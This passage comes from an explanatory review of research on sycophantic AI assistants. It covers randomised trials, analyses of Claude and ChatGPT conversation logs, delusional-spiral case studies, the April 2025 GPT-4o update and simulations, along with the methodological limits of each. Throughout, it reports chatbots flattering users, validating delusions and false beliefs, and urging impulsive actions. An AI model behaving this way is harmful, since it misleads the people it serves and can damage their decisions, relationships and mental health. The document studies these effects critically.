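The sycophantic assistant would score 0.6 points higher than the disapproving one and 0.3 higher than the neutral one, but 0.1 lower than the default. Companies would then gain little by making their assistants more agreeable, and could lose something by making them less so.

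Kirk and colleagues found a peak of this kind for relationship-seeking, which they controlled with a steering vector. People found moderately relationship-seeking versions of the model the most engaging and likeable, and liked the most intense ones less. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a setting of 0.28, where 0 is their unmodified model and 1 is the most relationship-seeking version in the trial. Nobody has measured the same curve for agreement.

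The conversations also differed. Ibrahim's participants brought personal situations, where people partly want to feel understood. Someone deciding how to split $1,000 between savings and shares may find reassurance a waste of time. The small chance that a choice would take effect probably explains little of the difference, because it is such a weak incentive.

### Advice from AI instead of people

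An assistant is more likely to replace friends as a source of advice if it gives people what they normally go to friends for. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in three single-session studies before starting their longer trial.

In the first study, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on and rated how important it was to get each of four kinds of support from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted more emotional support (understanding and care; *d* = 0.77), more esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths; *d* = 0.64) and somewhat more certainty about what to do next (*d* = 0.29) from people than from AI. They wanted practical information about equally from both.

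In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant and rated the support they received. The sycophantic assistant scored higher on emotional support (*d* = 0.54), esteem support (*d* = 0.73) and certainty (*d* = 0.39), but not detectably higher on information. The esteem result is close to a manipulation check, because the researchers had removed validating language from the neutral assistant's replies. The information result is more useful because it suggests that people didn't mistake affirmation for better practical advice.

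The third study measured what people expected from their next conversation with a friend, relative or partner. Its 592 participants each named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their situation with one of the two assistants. Those who used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make the other person understand them (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26). Both differences were slightly larger when the person they had named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

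People who feel they have talked enough might skip the conversation with a friend because of that feeling, but the study measured only expectations. The woman with the heating bill might feel she had covered everything with the assistant and still tell her sister the whole story that evening, because she enjoys complaining to her.

### The three-week trial

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 adults in the United States for three weeks. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations, each of at least seven turns, about topics such as relationships, careers and habits. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations.

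The researchers named four primary outcomes in advance. The table compares the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one on these and two other measures. A minus sign means the sycophantic group scored lower.

| Outcome | Primary? | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to seek advice from AI relative to close friends and family | Yes | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Feeling understood by other people | Yes | −0.08 | 0.295 |
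| Intellectual humility | Yes | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Yes | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | No, exploratory | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with other people | No | −0.03 | 0.719 |

The first result is the best experimental evidence so far that sycophancy can shift people towards asking AI for advice. On average, people still preferred asking those close to them over asking AI, but the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic assistant. The effect was not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice.

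The evidence is modest, though, because the *p*-value is adjusted for comparisons with more than one other assistant but not for the four primary outcomes the researchers tested. With four independent tests and no true effects, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be about 19%. The simplest correction for four outcomes would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which this result doesn't meet.

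The trial also doesn't show that people became steadily more dependent, because the difference in preference between the groups appeared early and then stayed level. Change from before the trial is hard to measure because the first survey asked about AI chatbots in general, while the later ones asked about the participant's own assistant. A smaller gap also doesn't mean that anyone asked friends for advice less often. The gap would also shrink if someone became more willing to ask the assistant and stayed just as willing to ask friends.

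Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and neutral assistants, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. People with the sycophantic assistant also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and intended more strongly to follow the advice, but these differences did not grow. They were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral assistant.

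Satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. About one person in five answering one point lower would produce this difference. The researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so the result should be replicated before it informs policy. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so if the sycophantic assistant harmed people's social lives, it did so by making them less satisfied with that time rather than by making them withdraw.

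Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judged their friends against the assistant. A statistical mediation analysis fits this explanation but can't establish it. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by their assistant, compared with 0.13 in the sycophantic group. The two groups felt about equally understood by other people, so the gap was narrower in the sycophantic group mainly because the assistant seemed more understanding.

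### What the group without AI adds

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* that whether chatbots do harm depends on what would have happened without them. The three null results in the three-week trial could mean that neither the sycophantic nor the neutral assistant had an effect, or that both had the same effect. Comparing both groups with the group that had no assistant can help distinguish these explanations.

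The group is of little use for interpreting the two positive results, which come from the weekly surveys. The difference in social satisfaction could therefore mean that the sycophantic assistant made people less satisfied or that the neutral one made them more satisfied. The second explanation is plausible, because someone who spends three weeks with an assistant that explains her friends' side of things may come to enjoy their company more. In that case, people who used the sycophantic assistant would have missed out on a benefit but been no worse off than if they had never used AI.

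People without an assistant also had nothing to do between the two surveys, so any difference between the groups could come from the time the assistant users spent thinking about their problems. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), the control group instead played word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day, while the other group chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot. This controls for the time and the typing, but not for talking about oneself.

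UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students either texted another student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence diary entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the diary. The chatbot looks harmless compared with the diary, but students who use it instead of texting someone miss out on that reduction in loneliness.

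### Other trials lasting weeks

Few other long trials varied sycophancy, so they mainly show how liking, attachment and social life change with repeated use.

Kirk and colleagues came closest, because their steering raised sycophancy along with warmth. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to an assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. People had tired a little of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. A company that compared two versions in a single session would therefore overestimate how much users would prefer the warmer one a month later.

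Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Each week, the researchers asked how sad people felt when their conversations ended. Sadness rose over the month with every version, but it was 6 points higher and rose faster with the relationship-seeking ones. The researchers describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern also found in some addictions. However, most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People are often a little sad when something ends, even if they had tired of it, so the rise may reflect the ending more than dependence.

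The topic of conversation affected reliance, a measure closer to dependence, more than the assistant's manner did. Kirk and colleagues defined reliance as wanting to discuss problems with the assistant between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information. Relationship-seeking raised reliance by 2.7 points, while talking about emotional and personal matters instead of UK policy raised it by 8.6. The effect of topic also grew, from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This is one of the few experimental signs of reliance that increase with use. However, the questions suit personal conversations better than political ones, because few people need to act on advice about policies such as rail subsidies.

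Kirk's trial also gives a reason for caution about Ibrahim's finding that people felt increasingly understood. Participants' sense of being understood and connected fell by 1.7 points a week, and fell fastest with the most relationship-seeking versions. The results may differ because the trials used different models, and because Kirk's participants had more sessions, half of them about politics only. Agreement may also keep its appeal longer than simulated friendship. Researchers would have to vary both in the same trial to find out.

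Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference between their three assistants in how good people felt in general. They cite similar results from Kirk and colleagues, from Phang and colleagues' 2025 work on ChatGPT, and from Luettgau and colleagues' 2025 study of personal advice.

In a related trial of ChatGPT, researchers asked people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day and surveyed them weekly about loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. They randomly assigned participants to nine combinations of conditions, which included personal and non-personal conversations but didn't vary how much the chatbot agreed with users. They also recorded how long people used the chatbot, which is valuable because any time beyond five minutes was voluntary. But if the heaviest users were also the loneliest, loneliness might have led them to chat more, instead of the other way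 round.

Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily follow personal advice from AI, but that it doesn't improve their well-being. They studied AI advice in general and didn't compare more and less sycophantic versions of it. But they measured whether people act on the advice, which most sycophancy experiments leave out.

Some people follow AI advice in important decisions. Lee reports a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. Of the 449 who had used it for mental health or counselling, 17.8% (about 80 people) said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey can't show how many of them would have made the same decision anyway, and a sycophantic assistant would be especially likely to recommend what its user had already decided to do.

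Results on loneliness are conflicting. Guingrich and Graziano found that 21 days with Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults found that chatbot conversations may leave people lonelier. Neither study was designed to test sycophancy.

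Sample size could explain much of the conflict. Guingrich and Graziano analysed 155 people, so their margin of error was about 0.3 standard deviations. If the French experiment had two equal groups, its margin would be below 0.04. An increase in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations would usually go undetected in the smaller trial but show up clearly in the larger one. The same is true of the effects of sycophancy, which were only about 0.2 standard deviations in Ibrahim's trial.

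### Use that persists or displaces something

None of these trials can measure dependence simply by counting conversations, because the researchers paid people to have them. Ibrahim's participants got a $10 bonus for finishing all 12 sessions, and Guingrich and Graziano's could earn up to $10 a week by using a chatbot or playing word games every day. Someone who is paid to chat daily may be dependent on the chatbot or may just want the money.

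A better test would measure use after payments to participants stop. Researchers could let participants keep using the same assistant for free and, with their consent, record how often they open it over the next three months. If people with the sycophantic version kept using it more than people with the neutral one, the difference would show a preference that lasted after the study ended. A group given word games would be a useful benchmark, since many people play Wordle every day and this isn't generally considered harmful.

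Researchers would also need to know what the assistant replaced. Suppose two women each spend 20 minutes a day discussing their problems with an assistant. One used to spend that time scrolling through videos, and the other used to phone her sister. Their usage records would be identical, but only the second woman has lost conversations with someone who might tell her she was being unfair. Asking about her total time with other people might not reveal this, because she may still see her sister every Sunday and talk about something else. The researcher would have to ask whom she last went to for advice, what it was about, and whether that person disagreed with her.

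## Evidence from real conversations and simulated users

The trials that lasted for weeks paid people to talk to an assistant. Companies' chat records show what people say to a chatbot when nobody is paying them, and cover enough users to capture events too rare to appear among a thousand volunteers. But researchers who use these records don't assign users to different assistants, and they rarely learn what a user did after the conversation.

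### How often Claude validates people who want guidance

For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues sampled 1 million conversations on the Claude website from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In 37,657 of these, the user asked what to do in their own life. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each of those conversations on whether the assistant was sycophantic, such as by giving in when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved.

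The grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

Anthropic's 9% can't be compared directly with the 87% that Cheng and colleagues reported. The 87% covers every explicit endorsement, deserved or not, and leaves out replies without a verdict. Anthropic counted only validation that the grader rated as excessive, and divided by all the conversations. The grader is a Claude model grading other Claude models, so it may miss the same things they do. Anthropic's researchers checked only a small subset of the grades by hand.

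People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks that pressure from users, combined with one-sided accounts, makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. If so, users are influencing the assistant, but its effect on them is still unknown.

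If the woman with the heating bill had been in the sample, the record would contain her question, the reply that her demand was completely reasonable, and perhaps "thanks, sending it now". It wouldn't show whether she sent the message, whether she would have sent it without that reply, or what her flatmate did. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and suggests interviewing users afterwards.

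Interviews would show what happened later, but they wouldn't provide a comparison group. If 40% of the users whom Claude validated went ahead with their plans, against 20% of the others, the validation might not explain the difference. Claude's replies depend on what people tell it, so the validated users may have had better plans, or may have argued harder for them because they had already made up their minds.

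### Users who say that their beliefs changed

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that sycophantic assistants affect users' beliefs and decisions in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest.

The researchers distinguish between potential and actual distortion. A conversation has severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot. The distortion is actual if the user shows signs of having adopted the false belief, for example by writing "you've opened my eyes" or acting on it. When the distortion concerns a user's actions, the sign is often regret. Some users, for example, sent a message the assistant had drafted and later wrote "it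 wasn't me".

| What the grader found | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

The assistant most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright invention. In most cases of sycophantic validation, the user asked for confirmation, got it, and built further claims on it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

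Because these events are so rare, small grading errors matter a lot. If the grader wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 4,000, about half of the 720 flagged conversations would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". That is a lenient test, because a grader that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

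They also think the true rates of actual harm are probably higher, because few people come back to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. This is convincing for actions, but for beliefs the count could also overstate the assistant's effect, since someone who thanks Claude for confirming a conspiracy theory may have believed it for years. Each record covers a single conversation, so the researchers couldn't check what the user had believed before it.

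Ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations hint at whether users notice the distortion. Conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those with signs that the user had acted and regretted it got a lower share. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model, because the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, or they may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

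### Conversations that ended in delusion

The most detailed records come from people who were badly harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations by 19 users. Some users answered a survey that sought people with harmful experiences, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. Several came to believe they had made discoveries such as faster-than-light travel, or that the chatbot was sentient, and one user died by suicide.

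The researchers drew up 28 categories, such as "user endorses a delusion", and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them to every message. On a test set of 560 items, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time. It labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages sycophantic. This figure includes messages that summarised what the user had said (36% of all chatbot messages), which good listeners also do. More worryingly, 37.5% of messages attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas.

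These rates can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions, because the researchers chose the cases by their outcome. If the same chatbots also flattered thousands of other heavy users in 70% of their messages, and those users stayed well, the flattery rate would not explain why these 19 didn't. A comparison would need logs from people who used the same models as much, on similar topics, without coming to harm. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, since they set out to describe delusional conversations, and they present their findings as correlations. For instance, conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The message may have kept the user talking, or people who were already infatuated may have written such messages and also stayed longer.

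The order of messages provides somewhat better evidence. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from people with delusional thinking to model how each side's delusional language affects later messages. A model in which the user and the chatbot influence each other fitted the logs substantially better than one in which the influence came mainly from the user. Over time, the strongest influence on the chatbot's delusional language was its own earlier messages. This counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo people who are already unwell. But a developing illness could also make both sides' language more delusional over time, and statistical models of the text can't fully rule that out.

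Users' own accounts are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them and positive feelings about it in about 10%. One user blamed ChatGPT's sycophancy for their deep conviction that a project would succeed. Such accounts can help researchers decide what to measure in experiments, but people who post about a chatbot aren't typical users, and someone whose project has failed may overstate the chatbot's role.

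### The GPT-4o update as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event that changes people's circumstances much as a researcher would, without anyone planning a study. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 looks like a good candidate. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by Friday. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Users hadn't chosen the update and OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance, so few could have expected to be flattered.

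OpenAI said that the ChatGPT update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It also said that it had tested the update on a small number of users before the launch, recording their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI chose this version because users came back more often, although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

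None of this shows whether anyone became more confident in a bad idea. OpenAI's account contains no data on users' beliefs or decisions, and nobody seems to have published a study that measured these before, during and after the update. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracks Reddit posts around the release of new models, but it measures what people thought of the product.

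A before-and-after study would also have needed a comparison group, because the update was live mainly over a weekend, when people may quarrel and reflect differently. In the invented example below, survey respondents who recently quarreled with someone rate how much they were in the right, from 1 to 7.

| | Weekend before | Weekend of the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 4.60 | 4.75 | +0.15 |
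| Users of another assistant | 4.55 | 4.60 | +0.05 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 0.10. It is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the standard deviation is 1.6 and each average comes from different people, the survey would need about 8,000 people in each of the four cells to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Surveying the same people twice would require fewer people, but most ChatGPT users won't have discussed a quarrel with it in those few days, which makes any average effect smaller.

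Outsiders could hardly have run such a study. They would have needed to know which version each user had and when, and to have been asking the right question before anyone knew that the weekend would matter. OpenAI was in a much better position because it had run a test before the launch. Companies normally assign users to versions at random in such tests, so asking both groups a few survey questions about recent decisions could have let OpenAI study the effects of sycophancy in everyday use as well as the versions' popularity.

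The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 offers a weaker opportunity for comparison. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users complained that the new model lacked GPT-4o's personality, and that OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. The people most attached to the old model could therefore return to it, so any later difference between users of the two models might come from who chose each one. The models also differed in much more than sycophancy.

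### An ideal reasoner who spirals

In a simulation, the researcher defines both the user and the assistant, and so knows everything about the user. Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to study whether sycophancy could lead even a perfectly logical person into a delusion.

The simulated user might be a woman who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a vaccine is safe. In fact it is safe. In each round she says "safe" or "dangerous", with probabilities that match her current belief. The assistant then looks at two pieces of evidence, such as news reports. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger, and the chances would be reversed if the vaccine were dangerous. In an impartial reply, the assistant passes on one of the two at random. In a sycophantic reply, it gives whatever evidence best supports what she has just said, and makes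 it up if necessary.

She assumes that every reply is impartial, so by Bayes' rule she multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 when the evidence points to danger and divides them by 1.5 when it points to safety. If she starts at even odds, she becomes over 99% certain that the vaccine is dangerous once she has seen twelve more pieces of evidence for danger than for safety, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

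The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of sycophancy. Spirals almost never occurred when the assistant was always impartial, but half the users spiralled when it was always sycophantic. Making one reply in ten sycophantic raised the rate detectably. An assistant that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's view, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one, so false information doesn't fully explain the effect of sycophancy.

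Spirals still occurred, though less often, when the sycophantic assistant could only choose which true report to pass on. This is because, in the settings above, the assistant contradicts the user only when both reports do. If she says "safe", for example, it passes on a report of danger only when both reports point to danger.

| What she says | Chance that an impartial reply points to danger | Chance that a sycophantic but truthful reply does |
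|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 40% | 16% |
| "Dangerous" | 40% | 64% |

At the start she says "dangerous" half the time and "safe" half the time, so 40% of the evidence points to danger with either assistant. But if she happens to receive three more reports of danger than of safety, she becomes 77% sure of danger and says "dangerous" more often. Above about 71%, more than half of the true reports she receives point to danger, and her belief tends to keep rising. Batista and Griffiths's argument also depends on selected evidence, but here each change in her belief affects what she says next, and therefore which reports she receives.

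Some users spiralled even when they knew the assistant might be sycophantic, and their risk was greatest when sycophancy was moderate. When at least 60% of the replies were sycophantic, these users noticed the pattern and spiralled less. Selectively presented facts misled them more than made-up claims did, probably because the selection is harder to spot.

The simulation shows that a delusional spiral doesn't require a gullible or irrational user. Its rates don't estimate how many real people spiral, because they depend on settings that Chandra and colleagues chose. Citing SycEval, they suggest that 50% to 70% of real replies are sycophantic, but SycEval's count includes cases where the assistant was right to change its answer. They describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist spiraling. That holds for someone who learns only from the assistant and believes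 what it says, but real users can ask a doctor, lose interest or ignore the chatbot.

### Users played by another AI

Other researchers have a language model play the user. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated users on real Reddit accounts. One group came from 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. The other came from people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering, matched to the first group on writing style and activity. The researchers gave GPT-5-nano five posts from each person and had it write replies in the same style, over 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models.

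A classifier then scored each message from 0 to 1 for language related to delusions. The scores rose over the conversation for the first group and stayed level or fell for the second. When the researchers adjusted the assistant's replies based on the user's current score, the scores rose much less.

The comparison between the groups shows that different simulated users behave differently with the same assistants. It doesn't show how much of the rise the assistant caused, because a model told to imitate someone who writes about paranoia might write about it more and more on its own. The researchers could have tested this by having the simulated users write 34 messages without replies. The result for the adjusted replies is more informative because the assistant's behaviour varied, but the change was in GPT-5-nano's text. Shimgekar and colleagues state that their findings are not clinical claims.

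Simulated users may also stay in a spiral that a person might leave, for example because the chatbot's praise had become tiresome. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a study of how to train models to imitate users, found that assistants told to play a user rarely end a conversation. It also found that detectors almost always recognise their messages as written by AI.

Many tests avoid this problem by fixing the user's side in advance. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) put eight models through 16 scripted scenarios about developing delusions, and the models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. Such a test measures only how a model behaves in the setting tested. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5 and, like Klem and Peters, found large differences between the programming interface and the chat window.

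*DelusionEval* (2026) uses real conversations instead of a script. It gives each model 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm, and examines how the model replies. The histories make the test more realistic, but these people were writing to a different chatbot and don't see the new replies, so the test can't measure how the replies would affect them.

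## Ruling out other explanations

Random assignment removes the differences between users that make chat records hard to interpret, but a randomised experiment can still show a difference between groups that sycophancy didn't cause, or hide one that it did.

### Participants who guess the purpose

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers because they have guessed what the researchers expect. Suppose an assistant repeatedly tells a participant that she was right to charge her flatmate two thirds of the heating bill, and the researchers then ask her to rate how right she was. If her real rating is 5 but she works out that the study is about flattery, she may answer 6 to be helpful, or 4 to show that flattery doesn't work on her.

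Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the assistant itself gives the hint. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, break down the difference between two groups as follows:

measured difference = true effect + demand effect in group 1 − demand effect in group 2

The demand effects cancel out only if they are equal, and a gushing assistant probably gives a stronger hint than a neutral one.

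If an effect appears mainly among people who can state the study's hypothesis when asked at the end, they may have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The pattern doesn't prove that they were, because people whom the assistant persuaded may also be more likely to notice what it was doing.

The standard way to bound demand effects is to add a stronger hint on purpose. In each group, researchers tell some randomly chosen participants that they expect higher answers than normal, and tell others that they expect lower ones. The table shows this method applied to the invented quarrel study, in which the average rating was 4.7 with a sycophantic assistant and 4.1 with a neutral one.

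| Group | Told to expect lower ratings | No hint | Told to expect higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic assistant | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Neutral assistant | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

The smallest plausible effect is 4.6 − 4.2 = 0.4, and the largest is 4.8 − 4.0 = 0.8. These bounds hold if people on average follow the hints rather than defy them, and if the added hint is stronger than any accidental hint in the study.

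With a standard deviation of 1.6, the hints in the table move ratings by about 0.13 standard deviations. De Quidt and colleagues found this average effect across 11 tasks, such as sharing money and working for pay. When they instead told people "You will do us a favor" if they chose more or less than they normally would, the average effect was 0.6 standard deviations. Hints that strong would widen the range in the example to between −0.4 and 1.6, which includes zero. The researchers think even the milder hint is stronger than those in typical studies, but an assistant that praises every message gives a less subtle hint than most studies do.

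Other explanations are hardest to rule out when effects are small. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the shift towards AI advice had a *d* of 0.19. If the milder hint had as large an effect there as in the economic tasks, the bounds would be about 0.06 and 0.32.

Direct tests of experimenter demand are mostly reassuring. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), researchers told the hypothesis to some of 2,254 people on Prolific, the online panel used in many sycophancy studies. People believed them, but their behaviour in a money-sharing game, their judgements of a moral dilemma and their attitudes to a group didn't detectably change. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) pushed the two sides of four classic comparisons in opposite directions and found no evidence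 that this eliminated or reversed the results.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* covers 252 effects of telling participants, or strongly hinting to them, what the researchers expected. On average, this moved answers 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, but the effect varied so much that in a new study it could be expected to fall anywhere from 0.46 away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it. Researchers therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from their results.

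de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough. In practice, this means describing the study neutrally, not telling participants that other versions of the assistant exist, and paying them according to their choices. Measuring performance instead of opinions isn't sufficient protection. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) warns that researchers often leave demand effects uncontrolled in such studies, yet a student who thinks the second of two chatbots is supposed to be better may simply work harder with it.

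A result that contradicts the obvious guess is also harder to attribute to participants trying to please the researchers. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, most specialists expected AI advice to push people further towards their first leaning, but it did the opposite. However, participants who state their leaning, talk to a chatbot and then choose might suppose that the researchers want them to change their minds. This could affect the comparison with no chat, but it matters less for the comparison between the two assistants, because both groups went through the same steps.

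### Changes that would have happened anyway

When people give a rating twice, the second can differ from the first even if nothing happened in between. They may have thought more about the question or become used to the scale. If researchers recruit people who feel unsure, some will also be surer the second time because they were less sure than usual when recruited.

Naveed and Fain found that confidence rose by 0.38 points on average, with no detectable difference between their four assistants. We'd expect this if most of the rise came from something all the discussions had in common, such as spending a few minutes on the topic. If confidence would have risen by 0.30 without a chat, the conversations added only 0.08.

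To test whether the default chatbot made people more confident, Batista and Griffiths compared the average change in confidence, +5.4 points, with zero (p = 0.009). That test can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of guessing three times. Confidence fell in the group that saw random examples, but those examples often contradicted people's guesses. A closer comparison would be with people who saw 2-4-6, got no further examples and still rated their confidence in three guesses.

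Researchers can remove this problem by having a comparison group answer the same questions at the same times, then subtracting that group's change. But giving the first rating may also affect how people respond to the assistant, and a comparison group doesn't correct for that. Many researchers cite earlier work that found no such distortion, but *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that this work consists of six experiments on convenience samples of fairly experienced respondents. Researchers could test for the distortion directly by asking only a random half of participants for the first rating.

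### People who leave before the end

Random assignment makes groups similar at the start. If more people leave one group than another, or different kinds of people leave (differential attrition), the groups may no longer be similar when researchers measure the outcome. For example, an assistant that contradicts people might drive away those who hate being wrong, and the people who stay would then seem unusually willing to change their minds.

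The first thing to check is the share of missing answers in each group. In the rule-discovery experiment by Batista and Griffiths, 16.1% of final confidence ratings were missing in the random group and 1.8% in the confirming group. An imbalance this large could have produced a false result, so it's worth calculating how much the missing ratings could have skewed it.

Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, so nobody's rating could change by more than 100 points. In the worst case for the researchers' conclusion, everyone missing from the random group became 100 points more confident and everyone missing from the confirming group became 100 points less confident.

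| | Random examples | Confirming examples |
|---|---|---|
| Final ratings missing | 16.1% | 1.8% |
| Average change among those who gave a final rating | −56.8 | +9.5 |
| Assumed change for everyone else | +100 | −100 |
| Average change for the whole group | −31.6 | +7.5 |

For the random group, the calculation is 0.839 × (−56.8) + 0.161 × 100 = −31.6. This reduces the gap between the groups from 66 points to 39. Under the same assumptions, about 41% of the random group's ratings would have to be missing to close the gap. Under the milder assumption that the people missing from the random group changed as much as the average person in the confirming group, the gap would be about 56 points.

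Small differences fail the same test much more easily. By the end, 14.1% of the disconfirming group and 5.9% of the default group had found the rule. Across all five groups, 9.5% of people gave no final guess. If each of these two groups lost that share, and everyone missing from the default group had found the rule while nobody missing from the disconfirming group had, the rates would become 12.8% for the disconfirming group and 14.8% for the default group, reversing the result. This pattern is very unlikely, but it shows that the finding, unlike the one about confidence, depends on assumptions about the people who left.

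In the three-week trial, 84.3% of people with an assistant finished all 12 sessions, and 90% of people without one finished both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout (p = 0.36), but the test statistic fits a comparison of three groups, so the test probably compared only the three assistants. Their analysis also assumes that the data they collected can account for who left, which would be false if people quit because an assistant annoyed them in a way no survey recorded.

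Researchers can reduce attrition by paying participants to complete the last survey and by contacting people who stop. They can also screen people before assignment, which can't unbalance the groups. Conlon and Schwardmann did this, removing the 13.6% who failed early checks. Their participants also went through every condition, so someone who quit early wasn't lost from only one condition.

### Several outcomes tested at once

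If a study measures enough outcomes, at least one will probably look significant by chance. A typical sign is a single result just under p = 0.05 among several that aren't significant, particularly if the researchers hadn't named it in advance as the main outcome.

Researchers can correct for this by setting stricter thresholds. The two usual methods rank the p-values from smallest to largest. The table shows each method's thresholds for four invented results.

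| p-value | Holm threshold | False discovery rate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Holm method accepts results down the list until the first p-value above its threshold, which gives two results here. It keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. The false discovery rate method accepts every result down to the last p-value below its threshold, which gives three. It allows some false positives but is designed to keep them to about 5% of the accepted results on average.

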